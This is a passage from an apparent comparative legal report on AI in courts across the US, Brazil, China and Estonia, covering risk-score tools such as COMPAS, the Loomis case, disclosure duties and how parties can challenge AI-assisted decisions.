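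The new council will also include two members of parliament, and the minister may join them. Judges will hold six of the eleven seats, but the chief justice gets one of these automatically, and the European Commission notes that such a seat does not count towards the half that should be judges elected by their peers.

Money may limit the new council more than its membership does. The lower courts spend 93% of their budget on staff and buildings, and their required cuts rise from €2 million in 2025 to €4.4 million in 2027. The council may therefore readily approve tools that promise savings but have little money to test them.

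### American courts without a national supervisor

The United States has no body like Brazil's CNJ, so the state or county that adopts a bail tool decides how to check it, often with studies from the developer. A 2019 California law requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. Validation means checking whether the scores predict well for the people local courts use them on, since a formula built on one state's records may predict poorly for defendants in another. Nobody had completed such a study of COMPAS for Wisconsin when the state's Supreme Court ruled on Loomis.

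Judges' own use of generative AI is even more loosely supervised. In July 2025, the office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance that allowed judges and staff to use AI, warned them against delegating core judicial functions to it, and asked them to verify its output. Individual courts were to write their own policies.

Two U.S. federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT, and in Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity. Lawyers in the two cases had noticed the mistakes, with no audit involved, and both judges had withdrawn the rulings. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who had demanded an explanation, the judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

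*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of the respondents had used AI tools in their judicial work (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026), but only 22.4% used them weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

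A random sample is better than a poll of volunteers, but 390 of the 502 judges did not reply. The ordinary margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and the missing answers add much more uncertainty. The share of the sample that had used AI would be about 14% if none of the 390 had used it and about 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey also dates from late 2025, and use has probably grown since then.

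Whether a U.S. federal clerk may use AI depends on the judge. One in three judges surveyed permit or encourage it in their chambers, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Two clerks in the same courthouse can therefore work under opposite rules, and a party is unlikely to know which rule applied to its case.

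Some states have gone further. New York's court system has an interim policy that binds all its judges and employees and requires AI training. A technology division decides which tools they may use. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is good at any particular legal task. The policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations.

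Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, argues that courts prescribe training, checklists and careful review because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail. Review works best for mistakes that are visible in the draft, such as a false citation. If a draft omits a binding precedent, the judge can discover this only by repeating the research. The rules in Brazil, China and the EU have the same problem because they all rely on a person checking the output. If judges knew a tool's error rates for particular tasks, they would at least know where to look. A court could measure those rates by testing the tool on old cases in which the relevant precedents are already known.

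A federal rule on AI evidence also looks unlikely soon. A draft published in August 2025 would have required machine-generated evidence to pass the reliability test for expert testimony when no expert presents it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes rulemaking held up by concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" the project. The draft would have done little about the tools judges use, because it concerned evidence offered by the parties, and the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings, where risk scores matter most.

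## What the parties are told

The American judges whose staff used ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2025 explained this only after lawyers had found mistakes in the rulings. Parties who know about the software from the start can look for mistakes at once. A party might learn four things:

- that the court used AI, so the lawyer knows to check the citations and look for arguments the judgment skips
- which system the court used, so the lawyer can look up tests of that product
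- how the system works in general, for example that it counts missed hearings but largely ignores the charge, so the lawyer can argue that it leaves out something important
- why it gave this result, for example that one missed hearing added two points, so the lawyer can show that the hearing should not have counted

| | That AI was used | Which system | How it works in general | Why it gave this result |
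|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, risk scores | Yes, where the score is in the file | Yes | Public for the PSA, secret for COMPAS | PSA: the defence can redo the sum. COMPAS: the defence sees only the answers that went in |
| United States, judges' generative AI | No nationwide duty | No | No | No |
| Brazil | The judge decides | A list of the court's models, but not the one used in the case | Plain descriptions; public findings on high-risk tools | Where technically feasible, and mainly for judges |
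| China | Top court's guidance is silent | Silent | A plain account of a tool's abilities and limits | Official bodies may examine the logic; no stated right for parties |
| Estonia, payment orders | Not expressly | No | The rules of the procedure are public | The debtor did not object in time |
| Estonia, high-risk AI from December 2027 | Yes | Not necessarily | The system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision |

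### State v. Loomis

The best-known American case on a secret formula began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences and said he had driven the car, but Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing. Together, the two offences carried up to 17 and a half years, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

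Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores. Three bar charts showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

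Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The case then went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ruled in July 2016. Loomis made three arguments there, all based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

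Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody could check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

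This argument is only partly convincing. Even if all 21 answers were true, Loomis could still dispute that they added up to a high risk, and to do that he needed to know how much each one counted. The court said he could point to other information that contradicted the score, but he would still be disputing it without knowing how it was calculated.

The outside evidence on accuracy was mixed. A 2007 study for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 follow-up found it reliable, and its general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, but its violence scale did not. One of the three scores against Loomis was a high violence score.

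Loomis also argued that a sentence must fit the individual, while COMPAS describes groups. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never been violent. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. The court accepted that a sentence based mainly on the score could violate due process, but held that a judge may consider the score alongside other factors.

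Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account, but the parties disagreed about how it did so. Loomis believed that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same gender. The state's version would probably have helped Loomis, because men reoffend more often on average, so a man will usually rank lower among men than among everybody. The court did not settle how the tool used gender. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

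The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of the scores. A judge may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the terms of supervision, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and give the judge five written warnings:

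- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
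- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Such warnings may achieve little. Loomis's file already contained the most important one, and the prosecutor and the judge cited the scores anyway. Telling a judge that the weights are secret doesn't explain how far to discount the score. A figure would help more, such as how many people with the same score later reoffended. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", but nobody can test the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without them.

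Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. One stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard for outsiders to check. The other said the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the company that made it. "The court needed all the help it could get," the justice wrote. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says the state's prison system still uses COMPAS to assess people at intake.

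### Idaho's open-formula law

Idaho took the opposite approach to trade secrets in its law on bail tools, in force since July 2019. The law was the first of its kind in the country, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). FindLaw's *Idaho Statutes Title 19. Criminal Procedure § 19-1910. Pretrial risk assessment tools* opens all records used to build or validate a tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may review the calculations and data behind their own scores, and neither the developer nor the user may invoke trade secrecy to withhold the records in a court case.

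Idaho's bill originally required risk assessment tools to be "free of bias". According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents asked whether such a strict rule would block attempts to use the tools to reduce jail populations. The phrase would also have been hard to apply because courts would have had to choose between conflicting tests of fairness, whereas open records let each side run its own test.

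The law covers only bail and pretrial release, so it would not have helped someone in Loomis's position, whose score came up at sentencing. In November 2024 the Idaho Supreme Court added a check on accuracy. Its order, *In re* (2024), allows Idaho courts to consider only approved bail tools from January 2025. The court approved the PSA and a tool from Virginia, on condition that they are validated locally within five years and every five years after that.

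In states without such a law, how much is disclosed may depend on the tool's owner. Civil rights groups want more than published formulas. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for the accused and their lawyers to have a real opportunity to inspect how a tool works. It also calls for scores to express the chance of success, because "73% likely to appear" gives a different impression from "27% likely to miss court".

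### Brazil's logs

Brazilian courts must tell the public a good deal about their AI tools, but they need not tell a party whether AI helped write the judgment in that party's case. Under the National Council of Justice's Resolution 615/2025, an electronic case system must show on its main screen which AI models it uses, with their versions and registration codes. The council must publish a plain-language list of the courts' AI tools and their risk classes. The public summary of a high-risk tool's impact assessment may leave out confidential or proprietary data.

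Under Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts, judges who use generative AI to help draft a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text. The court's system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and audits, but the resolution gives parties no express right to see the log. A lawyer can find out that a court runs a drafting assistant, but may not learn whether it drafted the paragraph that rejected the client's claim.

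The court's log also cannot record what someone types into a chatbot on a private account. A disclosure rule would have to start with the clerks, because judges may not know which AI tools their staff have used.

The resolution also entitles judges to more explanation than it does parties. Judges and court staff must be able to examine the assumptions and methods behind AI-generated content, while the public is entitled to clear general information about the use of AI. A bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would give people the right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. The lower house had not voted on it by March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

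### The Xiamen ruling and China's missing judgments

The 2022 Opinions of China's top court require transparency in general terms. Courts must explain in an easily understood way what their AI products can and cannot do, so that the results are predictable and traceable. But the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice points out that the Opinions do not specify whether courts must tell litigants about the use of AI. This weakens the Opinions' promise that users may decline AI services, because litigants cannot decline a service they do not know about.

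One Chinese court has demanded much more from litigants. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court was deciding whether an arbitration agreement was valid when it suspected that the claimant's lawyer had used AI for a submission. It held that anyone whose use of AI may materially affect the substance of a case must disclose it in full. The lawyer had to name the tools, describe the purpose and scope of their use, mark the relevant passages, confirm that a qualified person had checked everything, and promise to follow the rules on data and confidentiality. The court borrowed from a guideline for arbitrators, apparently because no Chinese court had dealt with the question before.

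In September 2025 the court turned the ruling into trial guidelines. They allow litigants to use AI but forbid them to fabricate or alter evidence with it. Litigants who use AI for evidence, important facts or anything else that may affect the outcome must hand over the settings, input data, prompts and method of checking.

A litigant in Xiamen must disclose how AI helped with a brief, including the prompts. Some of this is sensible, because an invented exhibit can mislead a judge, and the other side can look into it only if it knows where it came from. The demand for prompts goes too far, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the weakest point in the client's case would have to show the opponent that question. Yet no national rule, including the top court's Opinions, makes a Chinese judge disclose that AI drafted the judgment. Estonian lawyers have no general duty to tell the court about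 their use of AI, and Brazil's bar association asks lawyers to inform their clients in writing and get their consent.

If parties learn little about the tools, outsiders can still test them by studying large numbers of judgments. The research on differences between Beijing judges and on predicting sentences worked this way. China made such work possible with China Judgments Online, a public website that became one of the largest collections of court records in the world. Courts then cut back sharply. Figures from the Supreme People's Court, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, show the number of documents published each year:

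| Year | Documents published |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 (to December) | 5.1 million |

Chinese courts also took down old judgments. The online magazine ChinaFile cites a report that officials removed at least 11 million cases within three months in early 2021, although they may have put some back. *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, a university project from China Data Lab, has analysed more than 140 million records and found that whole categories of cases have disappeared since 2021.

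The top court blamed the website's inconvenience, poor search function and uneven standards. It also called the mass of online data a security threat, as Josephine Ma reported in the South China Morning Post. It announced two replacements, a full database of judgments for court staff and police only and a public archive of selected cases. The archive held 5,216 reference cases in December 2025, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor.

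The South China Morning Post reported that, after criticism, the court promised to publish more, including every ruling that could warn or educate the public. Publication has partly recovered. Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024) reports that this official total was 67.3% higher than the year before. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 8.8 million, less than half the 2020 total. The Supreme People's Court's latest work report implies that courts concluded about 33 million matters in 2024, roughly four for every document published. Many of the others, such as enforcement matters, may not have produced a judgment to publish.

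Which judgments are missing matters more than how many. Suppose a court sentences 100 thieves, 90 of them to about 24 months and ten to 36, and publishes only the 90. A researcher would find almost perfect consistency and might credit the sentence-deviation warnings for it. A collection of rulings chosen to educate the public has the same weakness, because the rulings were not chosen to be typical. Court staff can build and test their tools on the full internal database, but outsiders cannot check the results on the same data.

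Some courts had also begun to hide the names of judges and other court personnel, which makes it impossible to measure how much a sentence depends on the judge. In January 2026 Beijing ordered courts to stop hiding the names, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). This could again allow the kind of research that France has made a crime.

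### Estonia and the duty to inform

Payment orders are Estonia's most automated court decisions and come with the least disclosure about the software. This probably does debtors little harm, since the legal conditions for an order are public and debtors can stop an order by objecting. The harm would be greater if debtors mistook the order for a judge's finding that they owe the money.

According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Estonian judges must give reasons for their judgments but have no duty to disclose their own use of AI. Investigators who use technical means to gather evidence, however, must tell the people taking part in advance and explain the purpose.

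The EU's AI Act will add two rights for people whose cases involve high-risk AI. Under Article 26, a court that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if the decision has legal effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

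Article 86 does not entitle anyone to see the system's formula. If an assistant summarised the file and the judge wrote the reasons, the court could say so and would owe little further explanation. The explanation would help more if the summary had left out a defence argument, because the party would then know where the argument was dropped.

The duty to inform takes effect with the other high-risk duties on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so neither is likely to help Estonian litigants before then. They are also unlikely to cover payment orders, because the software for those is rule-based. The EU's data protection regulation may fill part of this gap, because its right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions applies whether or not the software counts as AI. However, member states can restrict that right to protect court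 proceedings.

### The case against disclosure

One argument against telling the parties that a judge used AI is that judges traditionally keep their deliberations private. They do not reveal which clerk wrote the first draft or how often they changed their minds, and the parties judge the ruling by its published reasons. On this view, if AI is another kind of clerk, a notice would only encourage losing parties to appeal over how the judge worked instead of what the judge decided. A standard notice on every judgment would also soon stop being informative.

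This argument works for spelling checks and transcripts but not for a risk score. A risk score is new information about the defendant, and is closer to evidence than to a clerk's draft. *Gardner* rests on the principle that a defendant must be able to respond to such information. Drafts and summaries fall in between. One line stating that the court used a named program to summarise the file would reveal nothing about the judge's thinking, and would be more useful than a general notice because the party would know what to check.

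Another worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. A Brazilian lawyer who files a thousand invented claims could reword them until the software that searches for abusive lawsuits no longer detected the similarity. Courts have good reason to keep the exact threshold of such a filter secret and let auditors examine it instead. The worry is much weaker for the PSA, which uses only age, charges and official records. To get a better score next time, a defendant has to come to court and stay out of trouble, as the court wants. COMPAS is more exposed because it also uses an interview, and a defendant who knew the weights could change their answers to get a better score.

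Companies also say that they will not invest in tools if competitors can copy them. Yet the PSA has spread widely with a public formula. Courts can also protect a secret while disclosing it to the defence. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, cited in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), argues that courts should order disclosure to the defence under a protective order, which forbids the recipients to pass the information on. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal case in New York, an expert witness examined COMPAS under strict confidentiality limits.

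A protective order works for a party with a lawyer, an expert and several months, but it is no use at a five-minute bail hearing, where the defence needs a formula already published and tested. Exceptions for trade secrets can also make a disclosure rule ineffective. The legal website Lawfare warns, in a discussion of state AI laws, that even legitimate redactions can leave the public unable to judge a system's risks. Brazil's public summaries could have the same problem if a court buys its tool from a company that considers most of the details proprietary.

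Secrecy is only part of the problem with large language models, because even the developer cannot fully explain why a model produced one sentence rather than another. A court can still keep the documents and instruction given to the model, a record of the model's version, and the first draft. If courts kept the first draft, as California's police must, an appeal judge could compare it with the signed judgment and see what the judge had changed.

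## How a person can challenge the result

When a court keeps the AI's first draft, it helps an appeal judge only if somebody appeals, and a useful appeal takes more than the right to file one. For example, an American defendant's bail score may be too high because a clerk counted a hearing that the defendant missed while in jail. To correct it before the case ends, the defendant has to know that the score exists and that the missed hearing added points. They need the jail record that proves the mistake and a judge who will recalculate the score instead of just rereading the total. Somebody, usually a lawyer, also has to know that the scoring rules exclude such hearings.

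A useful appeal needs notice, reasons, access to the data, a reviewer who does not depend on the same AI output, time and a lawyer. If each of these six conditions held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of cases. In practice they are linked, because a good lawyer can ask for the reasons and the data and get more time. Someone without a lawyer therefore often lacks several of the others too.

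### A debtor in Estonia

Most of these requirements do not apply to Estonia's payment order procedure. Someone who receives a proposal to pay €600 they have already paid has 15 days to object, or 30 if they live abroad. They fill in a form and do not have to give reasons. The objection ends the automated procedure, and the creditor must either drop the claim or prove the debt before a judge.

This takes little effort from anyone, because the court has nothing to weigh at this stage, but a debtor who doesn't respond is treated as having consented. Based on the 2025 figures, between 22% and 35% of debtors appear to have objected, depending on how many claims closed without an order because the debtor objected. If one in twenty of the 21,451 orders issued that year was for money the person did not owe, more than 1,000 people would have faced enforcement because they had not returned a form.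 After the order is issued, the debtor can appeal only on limited grounds, chiefly that they had no fair chance to object or that the claim did not qualify for the procedure.

Free legal advice might reach some of the people who stay silent. In autumn 2025 it emerged that the government planned to stop giving poor people free or discounted basic legal advice from the start of 2026 and to offer a chatbot instead. In *Right to a fair trial*, a chapter of an Estonian human rights report, Tehver objects that a chatbot cannot replace a qualified lawyer. That is a fair objection for a lawsuit, but a good chatbot could easily explain a payment proposal and help with a form that requires no reasons. However, people who ignore the court's letter may well ignore the chatbot too.

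### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to object to automated decisions. They have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, unless a national law with suitable safeguards allows it. Estonia's procedural code allows automated payment orders, and the debtor's right to object is the obvious safeguard.

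In criminal cases, Section 21 of Estonia's Personal Data Protection Act generally bans solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice concludes that AI may not make binding decisions in criminal proceedings without meaningful human involvement. By March 2026, Estonia had reported no formal review of an AI system used in its courts.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign whatever the software produces. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it weighed the data, and argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender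 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

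Both rulings concern companies, but the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would also fit a judge who nearly always signs what a program proposes. The court did not define how much reliance is too much, and this would be hard to decide because a judge who accepts a program's proposals in 97% of cases might be relying on it heavily or might simply agree with it. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts' judicial work, so a party would have to make the argument on appeal.

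Estonia has since written rules for automated decisions by public authorities. A government bill of February 2026 gives people in an automated administrative procedure the right to deal with a person and to be heard, and requires the authority to tell them about these rights. Parliament passed it on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions, according to the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026). The law is technology-neutral, so nobody has to prove that the software was AI. That question had already come up in 2022, when the Tallinn Administrative Court had to explain what AI was in a dispute of this kind.

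The main disagreement was over decisions that require judgment. In *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, the University of Tartu's law faculty objected that an earlier draft let authorities automate any decision within their powers, including those that involve discretion or vague legal terms. The government's bill then required a special law to automate either of these kinds of decision. In committee, the justice ministry called this too restrictive, and members kept the requirement only for discretionary decisions, according to minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026). They voted six to one against an opposition proposal to ban automation of both kinds.

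The narrower rule leaves a gap because an authority could automate a decision without a special law even when the decision depends on a vague legal term. Whether a loan was "responsible", the question that stopped payment orders on consumer credit, depends on such a term. The new rights also apply only to administrative authorities, so they do not help someone who receives a payment order from a court.

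Pilving describes an Estonian Supreme Court ruling on logging permits that the Environmental Board's software had issued for a protected green network. The municipality had not specified how to protect the area, so the board had broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the software to consider the area's needs. The court declared the permits unlawful. It accepted that software may make standard discretionary decisions, but held that an official must make complex or unusual ones. The challengers only had to show that the software had left out something the law required, not how its code worked.

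A person challenging a decision also has to prove what the authority decided and when. The ministry gave the example of a car tax decision, which is first stored as a database entry. The system creates a file with an electronic seal only when the person downloads the decision. The Supreme Court wanted the law to require a seal on automated decisions. The ministry thought the existing rules were enough and pointed out that decisions must be dated anyway.

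On the day parliament created the right to deal with a human official, it also raised the fees for appeals to the administrative courts by an average of 200%, roughly tripling them, according to the Riigikogu. Talking to an official is free, and poorer people can still get financial help to appeal.

### Bail and sentencing appeals in the United States

An American defendant has the best chance of correcting a bail score at the bail hearing. Appeal courts usually review whether the judge abused their discretion, the standard that New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted for pretrial detention in *State v. S.N.* (2018). Because the score is only one factor the judge considered, an appeal court can find that it was wrong and still uphold the decision. Someone in jail on a minor charge may also plead guilty and go home before an appeal court reads the file.

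A person appealing a sentence has more time but faces the same difficulty. In *Loomis*, for example, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2017, and later challenges to risk tools have had mixed results.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals ordered a new hearing because a man could not check the information behind his score on the LSI-R, a commercial questionnaire. The judge had used it to set the terms of his probation but let the defence see only a summary. In *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether a risk tool violated due process, because the defendants had not raised the point at sentencing. A defence lawyer who learns how a tool works only after sentencing may therefore be too late to challenge it.

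In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother also failed in her suit against the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a risk formula. She sued after her son was killed and police arrested a man who had been on pretrial release. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim because the formula is not a "product" under New Jersey's product liability law.

In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), people seeking parole in New York for crimes they committed as minors alleged that COMPAS punished them for their youth. The court let their expert inspect the data used to build the tool but did not decide what the data proved. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far in reading the order as an implicit position against using age in risk scores. Walls and the *Flores* plaintiffs won access to information, but neither obtained a ruling that the tool was invalid.

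Equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment by the state, offers a different argument. The US courts demand more or less justification depending on the trait that a government uses to distinguish people. Nguyen and colleagues apply these levels of scrutiny to risk tools:

| Trait | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show | Use in risk tools |
|---|---|---|---|
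| Race, national origin | Strict | The least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest | Neither COMPAS nor the PSA asks for race |
| Sex | Intermediate | A substantial link to an important interest | COMPAS uses it; the PSA does not |
| Age | Rational basis | A rational link to a legitimate interest | Both use it |

A Black defendant who challenged COMPAS using ProPublica's figures would probably lose. The formula does not use race, so the strict test would not apply automatically. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the US Supreme Court held that a law's unequal effect on racial groups is relevant but does not by itself prove unconstitutional discrimination. The defendant would have to show that officials intended to discriminate, and a gap in false positive rates does not show this.

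An equal protection claim based on sex is more likely to succeed. Loomis challenged the use of gender only on due process grounds, so Wisconsin never had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. The state could point to the difference in reoffending rates between men and women, but it would have to explain how the tool used gender, which the *Loomis* court never settled. Pennsylvania's rules for its sentencing tool include sex and age, while Oregon has rules that leave out both. New Jersey law forbids release recommendations that discriminate by gender, race or socio-economic status, so a defendant there can rely on the statute without meeting a constitutional test.

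Age is the weakest ground for a challenge, because a state needs only a rational reason for giving young defendants extra points on the PSA, such as higher rearrest rates among young people.

Defendants also need data on other people. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a case about race and the decision to prosecute, the Supreme Court required proof that prosecutors had not prosecuted people of another race in a similar situation. A defendant rarely has such records. California's law on bail tools helps by requiring validation reports to cover risk levels and release decisions by race, gender and ZIP code, along with the weight the tool gives each item.

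Nguyen and colleagues found that state rules often address unequal results between groups, or which facts a tool may use, but rarely whether similar people get similar scores. They propose asking three questions about each trait: whether the formula should leave it out, whether groups should get equal results, and whether to ignore it when deciding if two defendants are alike. In their earlier experiment, most lay participants wanted race, sex and age left out of the formula, but the results suggested that sex and age, though not race, could count when deciding if two defendants are alike. The framework could help an auditor choose what to test, but no court has to follow it. It is also aimed at tools. A points system gives two people with the same record the same score by design, and unequal treatment may begin when judges override that score.

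### Appeals, habeas corpus and complaints in Brazil

A Brazilian litigant can challenge the defects that AI typically causes in a judgment without knowing whether AI wrote it. Under the 2015 code of civil procedure, a judgment lacks proper reasons if it ignores an argument that could have changed the result, or cites a precedent without explaining why it fits the case. If a judgment never mentions a bank customer's receipt, for example, the customer has five working days to ask the judge to address it, and normally 15 to appeal. If an appeal is on hold because software such as ATHOS helped put it in the wrong group, the party can ask the court to resume it by showing that it raises a different question.

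This partly makes up for the lack of a duty to disclose the use of AI. But it does not help when a summary subtly changes the emphasis of the evidence, because the judgment will look complete.

Habeas corpus protects people who are in custody or at risk of it. It is free, and anyone can file it without a lawyer, for themselves or someone else. In two habeas corpus cases that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice cites, HC 598.886/SC and HC 712.781/RJ, the Superior Court of Justice held that a flawed identification from photographs could not safely support a conviction.

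Those rulings are likely to matter more as facial recognition spreads. In 2019 police in Rio de Janeiro arrested a woman because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched her to someone who was already in prison. The rulings concern witnesses who look at photographs, so a defence lawyer would have to argue that a software match deserves at least as much caution. Under new federal rules from 2026, police who use AI to generate the other faces in a photographic line-up must record the tool and its settings and keep the files for review, including by the defence. The rules bind the federal police but are optional for state forces.

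A complaint to a judicial inspectorate or the National Council of Justice can expose misconduct that no single litigant could see, as with the judge whose output jumped to 969 decisions in a month. But a complaint concerns the judge's conduct and does not change the judgment. Each person affected still has to learn of the investigation and then appeal or, once the deadline has passed, use one of the narrower procedures for reopening a final judgment.

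Courts may refuse to consider an appeal if the litigant used AI carelessly. In July 2025 a São Paulo court refused to consider an appeal because it relied on invented authorities, imposed a penalty of one minimum wage and notified the bar association. In Santa Catarina a court imposed a 10% fine after a lawyer admitted using ChatGPT. Courts need some deterrent because invented precedents waste time, but the client may suffer for the lawyer's mistake.

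### One appeal and a retrial in China

Chinese law allows one ordinary appeal. Suppose a woman stole 8,000 yuan and turned herself in, but the software missed the surrender, the prosecutor proposed a sentence that was too long, and the judge imposed it. She has ten days to appeal the judgment. The higher court must review all the facts and the law, not only the points she raises, which helps somebody without a good lawyer. The court cannot increase her sentence if she is the only one who appeals.

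That protection disappears if the prosecutors also challenge the judgment. They have sometimes done so when a defendant who signed a statement under the leniency procedure appealed, arguing that the defendant no longer deserved the reduction. A defendant who wants to dispute the software's number may therefore decide that accepting it is safer.

The higher court must hold a hearing if the appeal disputes facts that could affect the conviction or sentence, such as the woman's surrender. If she argued only that the software's usual sentence for this kind of theft was too high, the judges could decide without a hearing, after questioning her and considering her lawyer's views.

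In China, a convicted person can petition a court or a procuratorate for a retrial after the appeal. The grounds include new evidence, unreliable evidence, a wrong application of the law and procedural violations that may have affected the outcome. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation also covers clearly inappropriate sentences, but a sentence that is a few months too long would rarely qualify. A petition does not suspend the sentence, so someone serving a year may be free before anyone reopens the case.

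Courts and prosecutors can also start a retrial themselves. Software could help, since the system that nine procuratorates tested in 2022 and 2023 searched judgments for errors that could justify a retrial. It would be most useful to defendants if it searched as thoroughly for sentences that were too long as for those that were too short.

### When both courts use the same software

An appeal is useful because a second group of judges may notice what the first judge missed, but this is less likely if both consult the same program. In an invented example, appeal judges working without software would correct 40 of 100 appealed sentences that are too long. If software caused 60 of those mistakes, and judges who see the same number on their own screens correct only 10% of them but still 40% of the rest, they would correct 6 + 16 = 22 sentences. In that case, appeals would lose much of their value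 even though every judge remains free to disagree.

This problem could arise in China, where prosecutors and judges already share sentencing software. Several courts use one such program, Little Judge Bao, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court hears appeals from the city's district courts and uses an assistant that runs on the top court's model. In Yibin, alerts about a pending case go to a higher-ranked court. If judges from that court advise on the case and their colleagues later hear the appeal, the higher court will partly be reviewing its own advice.

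Brazil could have a similar problem with text if a trial judge and an appeal judge both use APOIA and read summaries that omit the same argument. The party's right to a second opinion would then offer little protection on that argument.

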